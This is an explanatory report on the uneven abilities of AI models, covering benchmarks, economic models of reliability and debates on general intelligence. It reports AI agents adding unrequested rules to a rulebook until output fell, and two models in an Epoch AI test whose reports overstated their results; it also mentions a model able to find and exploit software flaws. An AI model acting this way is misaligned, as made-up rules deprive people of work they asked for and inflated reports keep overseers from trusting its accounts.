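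Over 12 days, the rulebook grew to 204 sections and about 87,500 words. The agents added a rule for every new problem and never removed one. New worlds had been appearing by the hundred, but their production slowed to about ten a day. The model did much the same with a research paper, lengthening it to 182 pages by answering each criticism with another analysis. Mollick eventually had the model set up a separate team of consultants to review the process, and output recovered to more than 30 worlds a day.

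Mollick remarks that many human organisations behave like this, and he accepts that his vague instruction to polish the worlds started it. His account is one person's experience with projects he chose himself, but it agrees with Epoch AI's results in that the model did hard technical work very well and was poor at judging whether anyone wanted the result.

### Physics problems and an unsolved research task

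Two tests from October 2026 show the same contrast in research. *TheoPhysEval* (Chandra and colleagues, 2026) gave GPT-6 Astra 50 unpublished calculations in theoretical physics that might each take a world expert up to about a day. It got 49 of the final answers right, at an average cost of less than $3 each. The researchers first marked several of its answers wrong, then found that the mistakes were in the human solutions.

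In the other test, *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (2026), Epoch AI asked two models to invent a method for training AI. It compared their results with those of a recent human-developed method that neither model had seen. After experiments costing thousands of dollars, GPT-5.6 Sol achieved 15 per cent of the human method's improvement and Claude Fable 5 2 per cent. Both models' reports overstated the results.

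A physicist had already turned each of Chandra's problems into a question with one correct answer, which is often a large part of the work. In Epoch AI's test, the models had to decide what to try and when to give up on an idea. The two tests also used different models, and GPT-6 Astra is newer than GPT-5.6 Sol, so some of the difference in results could come from progress between models. Epoch AI also tried two newer models, which did better but didn't fully solve the task. But these models had already been exposed to the human method, so their results don't show how well they would have done at inventing one.

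### How quickly a gap can close

Results on ARC-AGI-3, the latest successor to the puzzles that Chollet published in 2019, suggest that none of these weaknesses has to be permanent. The test consists of small games without instructions, so players have to experiment to find out what the controls do and how to win. When the ARC Prize Foundation introduced it in March 2026, people could solve all the games, but the best models scored below 1 per cent. In November, GPT-6.2 Astra scored 100 per cent.

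It did so with software adapted to OpenAI's models. On the standard setup, the same model scored 70.3 per cent and Claude Fable 5.2 scored 79 per cent (Mowshowitz, 2026, *Fable 5.2 is the New Bazooka*). Fable 5.2 is therefore ahead when both use the standard setup, but anyone who compares only the headline figures would rank it behind.

Costa points out that a score always depends on the version of the test, the instructions and software around the model, the computing budget and the judge, as well as on the model itself. Which of GPT-6.2 Astra's two scores is more informative depends on what someone wants to know. A customer who can use the adapted software will care about the 100 per cent. Chollet wanted to know how well a system copes with situations its developers didn't prepare it for, and the 70.3 per cent is probably the better guide to that.

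Even the lower score is a very large improvement over eight months, so a list of things AI cannot do may be out of date within a year. But in the month GPT-6.2 Astra mastered these games, it failed to meet Epoch AI's standard for employees. Learning an unfamiliar game evidently requires only some of the abilities needed for ordinary office work.

### Why users misjudge a model's reliability

In *A Model of Artificial Jagged Intelligence* (2026), the economist Joshua Gans models why a good average score can mislead users. In his model, tasks lie along a line, and the AI has the correct answers at scattered points. Between these points it has to estimate, and its estimates are worst in the middle of a wide gap.

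Gans compares this to a bridge whose pillars are the points the AI knows. Half the spans are two metres long and half are eight, so the average span is five metres. Someone walking across spends only 20 per cent of the distance on short spans and 80 per cent on long ones. The average span under her feet is therefore

*0.2 × 2 + 0.8 × 8 = 6.8 metres*

In the model, the correct answer varies between known points like a random walk, and the AI's average squared error within a gap is one-sixth of the gap's length. A user gains 1 from an answer, minus the error divided by *q*, where *q* is how much error she can tolerate. The table uses *q* = 1.

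| | Short span | Long span | Whole bridge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of the walk | 20% | 80% | 100% |
| Average error | 0.33 | 1.33 | 1.13 |
| Average gain to the user | +0.67 | −0.33 | −0.13 |

A user who can't tell the spans apart would do better not to use this AI. But if she relied on the five-metre average, she would expect an error of 0.83 and a gain of 0.17, and would wrongly use it. A user who knows where the pillars are can use the AI only on short spans and gain 0.2 × 0.67 = 0.13 per task.

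Doubling the number of pillars shortens the spans to one and four metres. Blind use is then worthwhile, with an average gain of 0.43, but the walker still covers 80 per cent of the distance on the longer spans. Gans thinks this is why users of much better models still run into surprising failures. Users can learn from experience where a model is reliable, but he shows that they learn slowly when tasks vary in many ways.

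Gans's model depends on two assumptions that may not hold. The first is that a benchmark gives every span equal weight, whatever its length, which produces the misleading average of five metres. A benchmark made from a random sample of the user's own tasks would give the right figure of 6.8. The second is that the pillars are scattered without regard to where people walk. Developers try to improve models at the tasks their customers do most, so users might meet fewer gaps than the average suggests. Gans's point about knowing where the pillars are holds whether or not these assumptions do, and it fits the consultants' results, which depended on recognising when to ignore GPT-4.

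### From a mathematics score to a tax return

Psychologists would call the employer's problem one of construct validity. Kearns observes that nobody really cares how a model does on a particular mathematics benchmark, only whether it can do mathematics well enough to, say, file a tax return. Concluding from the benchmark score that the model can file the return requires a series of claims, each of which can fail separately.

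Suppose a model scores 95 per cent on a benchmark of word problems, and an accountant wonders whether it could prepare her clients' returns. She would have to accept that:

1. The model really solved the problems.
2. Solving them takes mathematical ability.
3. The ability holds up with real clients' documents.
4. Preparing a return takes little else that the model lacks.

The score itself may be wrong, because the problems or their answers might have been in the training data. Melanie Mitchell recalls in *Jagged Intelligence*, in The Yale Review, that GPT-4 did exceptionally well on programming problems published before its training data ended in 2021, and much worse on later ones.

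A model can also solve new problems without having the ability that people assume. Mitchell describes a problem that Apple researchers used to test models. Oliver picks 44 kiwis on Friday, 58 on Saturday and twice Friday's number on Sunday, but five of Sunday's kiwis are rather small. The answer is 44 + 58 + 88 = 190, since small kiwis still count. Irrelevant details like this made all the models in one of the Apple studies do substantially worse. Current models may well ignore the detail about size, but a client's papers are full of figures that don't belong in the calculation.

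An accountant's clients supply blurred receipts and contradictory bank statements. Skill on tidy test problems may not carry over to such records, just as a robot's skill in a simulator may not carry over to the real world. Mathematics is also a small part of the job, and scores on word problems are not evidence of the other skills it requires, such as knowing tax law and noticing that a client who let out a flat last year hasn't mentioned any rent this year.

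If she were 90 per cent sure of each claim, given that the earlier ones were true, she could be only 66 per cent sure of all four (0.9⁴). She would do better to skip most of the chain and test the model on some of last year's returns, for which she already has correct versions. Fifty returns without a mistake would be good evidence, though the true error rate could still be as high as about 6 per cent, and the result would apply only to clients like last year's.

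Organisations with hundreds of tasks can't test each one this way. Prunty, Tešić and colleagues (2026), in *Using Profiles of Cognitive Capability to Assess AI Suitability for Workplace Tasks*, propose measuring abilities instead. They compare a benchmark score to a high jumper's success rate, which is of little use without the height of the bar. Knowing that she cleared 85 per cent of her attempts doesn't tell us how high she can jump, but if we know she can reliably clear two metres, we can predict that she will fail at three. They chose 18 basic abilities, such as working memory and understanding other people, and estimated them for six AI systems from benchmark questions graded by how much of each ability they require. They also asked 410 employees in six fields how important each ability was to their work.

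Combining the two gives a score for how well a system suits a job. Prunty and colleagues acknowledge that this score, a weighted average, doesn't check whether the system is good enough at each ability. A system that is excellent at three equally important abilities and very poor at a fourth could still score well. Mollick (2025), in *The Shape of AI*, argues that a single weak step can stop AI from taking over a whole process, and that when developers fix that step, AI may suddenly be able to do much more. The accountant's model, for example, could go from useless to very useful just by learning to read blurred receipts.

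### Whether AI already has general intelligence

Results this uneven leave room for disagreement about whether current AI is generally intelligent. Chen, Belkin and colleagues (2026) argue that it is in a Nature comment article, *Does AI already have human-level intelligence?* They point out that no person is an expert in everything, and that people consider one another generally intelligent without requiring perfection. In their view, general intelligence means having a broad range of abilities with enough depth in each. They think language models that converse fluently, solve olympiad problems and help with research meet that standard.

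Mitchell's article in The Yale Review is much more sceptical. She writes that in people, one kind of skill can often predict similar skills, but this isn't true of AI. She also says that benchmark results rarely predict what a system can do in the real world, and that AI researchers haven't generally adopted the careful control experiments psychologists use to study babies and animals.

Her claim about prediction is too strong for comparisons between models, because models that do well on one benchmark usually do well on others. It holds up better for a single model. Knowing that GPT-4 could draft a good press release did not help the consultants predict that it would misread a spreadsheet and some interviews, and Fable 5.2's skill with the keyboard was no sign that it would overload a project with rules.

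Chilson and Schwitzgebel object to a single scale with narrow AI at the bottom, people in the middle and superintelligence at the top. They define general intelligence as the ability to achieve a wide range of goals in a wide range of environments, and say there is no neutral way to combine performance across those goals and environments into one number. One reasonable set of weights might rank a model above people and another might rank it below them. Similarly, we can't rank a self-driving car and a chess program just by noting that each can't do the other's task.

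They would agree with Chen and colleagues that blunders don't disprove general intelligence, but they think success at one type of task doesn't prove it either. Chen's group can reply that their case rests on success at many kinds of task, which is much better evidence than one high score. That seems right, and it means that collecting blunders won't easily refute their argument. The problem with the term "human-level" is that people who hear it will expect a model to do the job of a person with the same qualifications, and the results from freelance projects and from Epoch AI's office show that it often can't yet.

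### Narrow skills with large effects

A system can be important without being general. OpenAI reports that GPT-6 Astra meets its "Critical" threshold for cybersecurity, the highest level of risk in the company's safety rules, partly because it can find and exploit previously unknown flaws. On ExploitBench, a test of turning known flaws into working attacks, it scored 100 per cent, compared with 78.5 per cent for GPT-5.6 Sol. GPT-6 Astra is a general model, but if it broke into a hospital's records, the harm would be the same even if it were bad at everything else.

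METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) examined how much AI was speeding up Anthropic's own work. According to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), METR concluded that progress was about twice as fast as before, with a range of 1.3 to three times, and that AI probably caused most of the increase. Outsiders can't fully check this, because Anthropic removed the majority of the evidence METR had found most informative.

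A doubling in speed could be consistent with Epoch AI's finding that models were poor at inventing a training method. Suppose researchers used to spend half their time writing code and running experiments, and half deciding what to try and interpreting the results. If AI made the first half take no time, they would finish projects twice as fast, but they could not go any faster until AI helped with the second half too. METR, however, saw no bottleneck that would keep progress at Anthropic from accelerating further.
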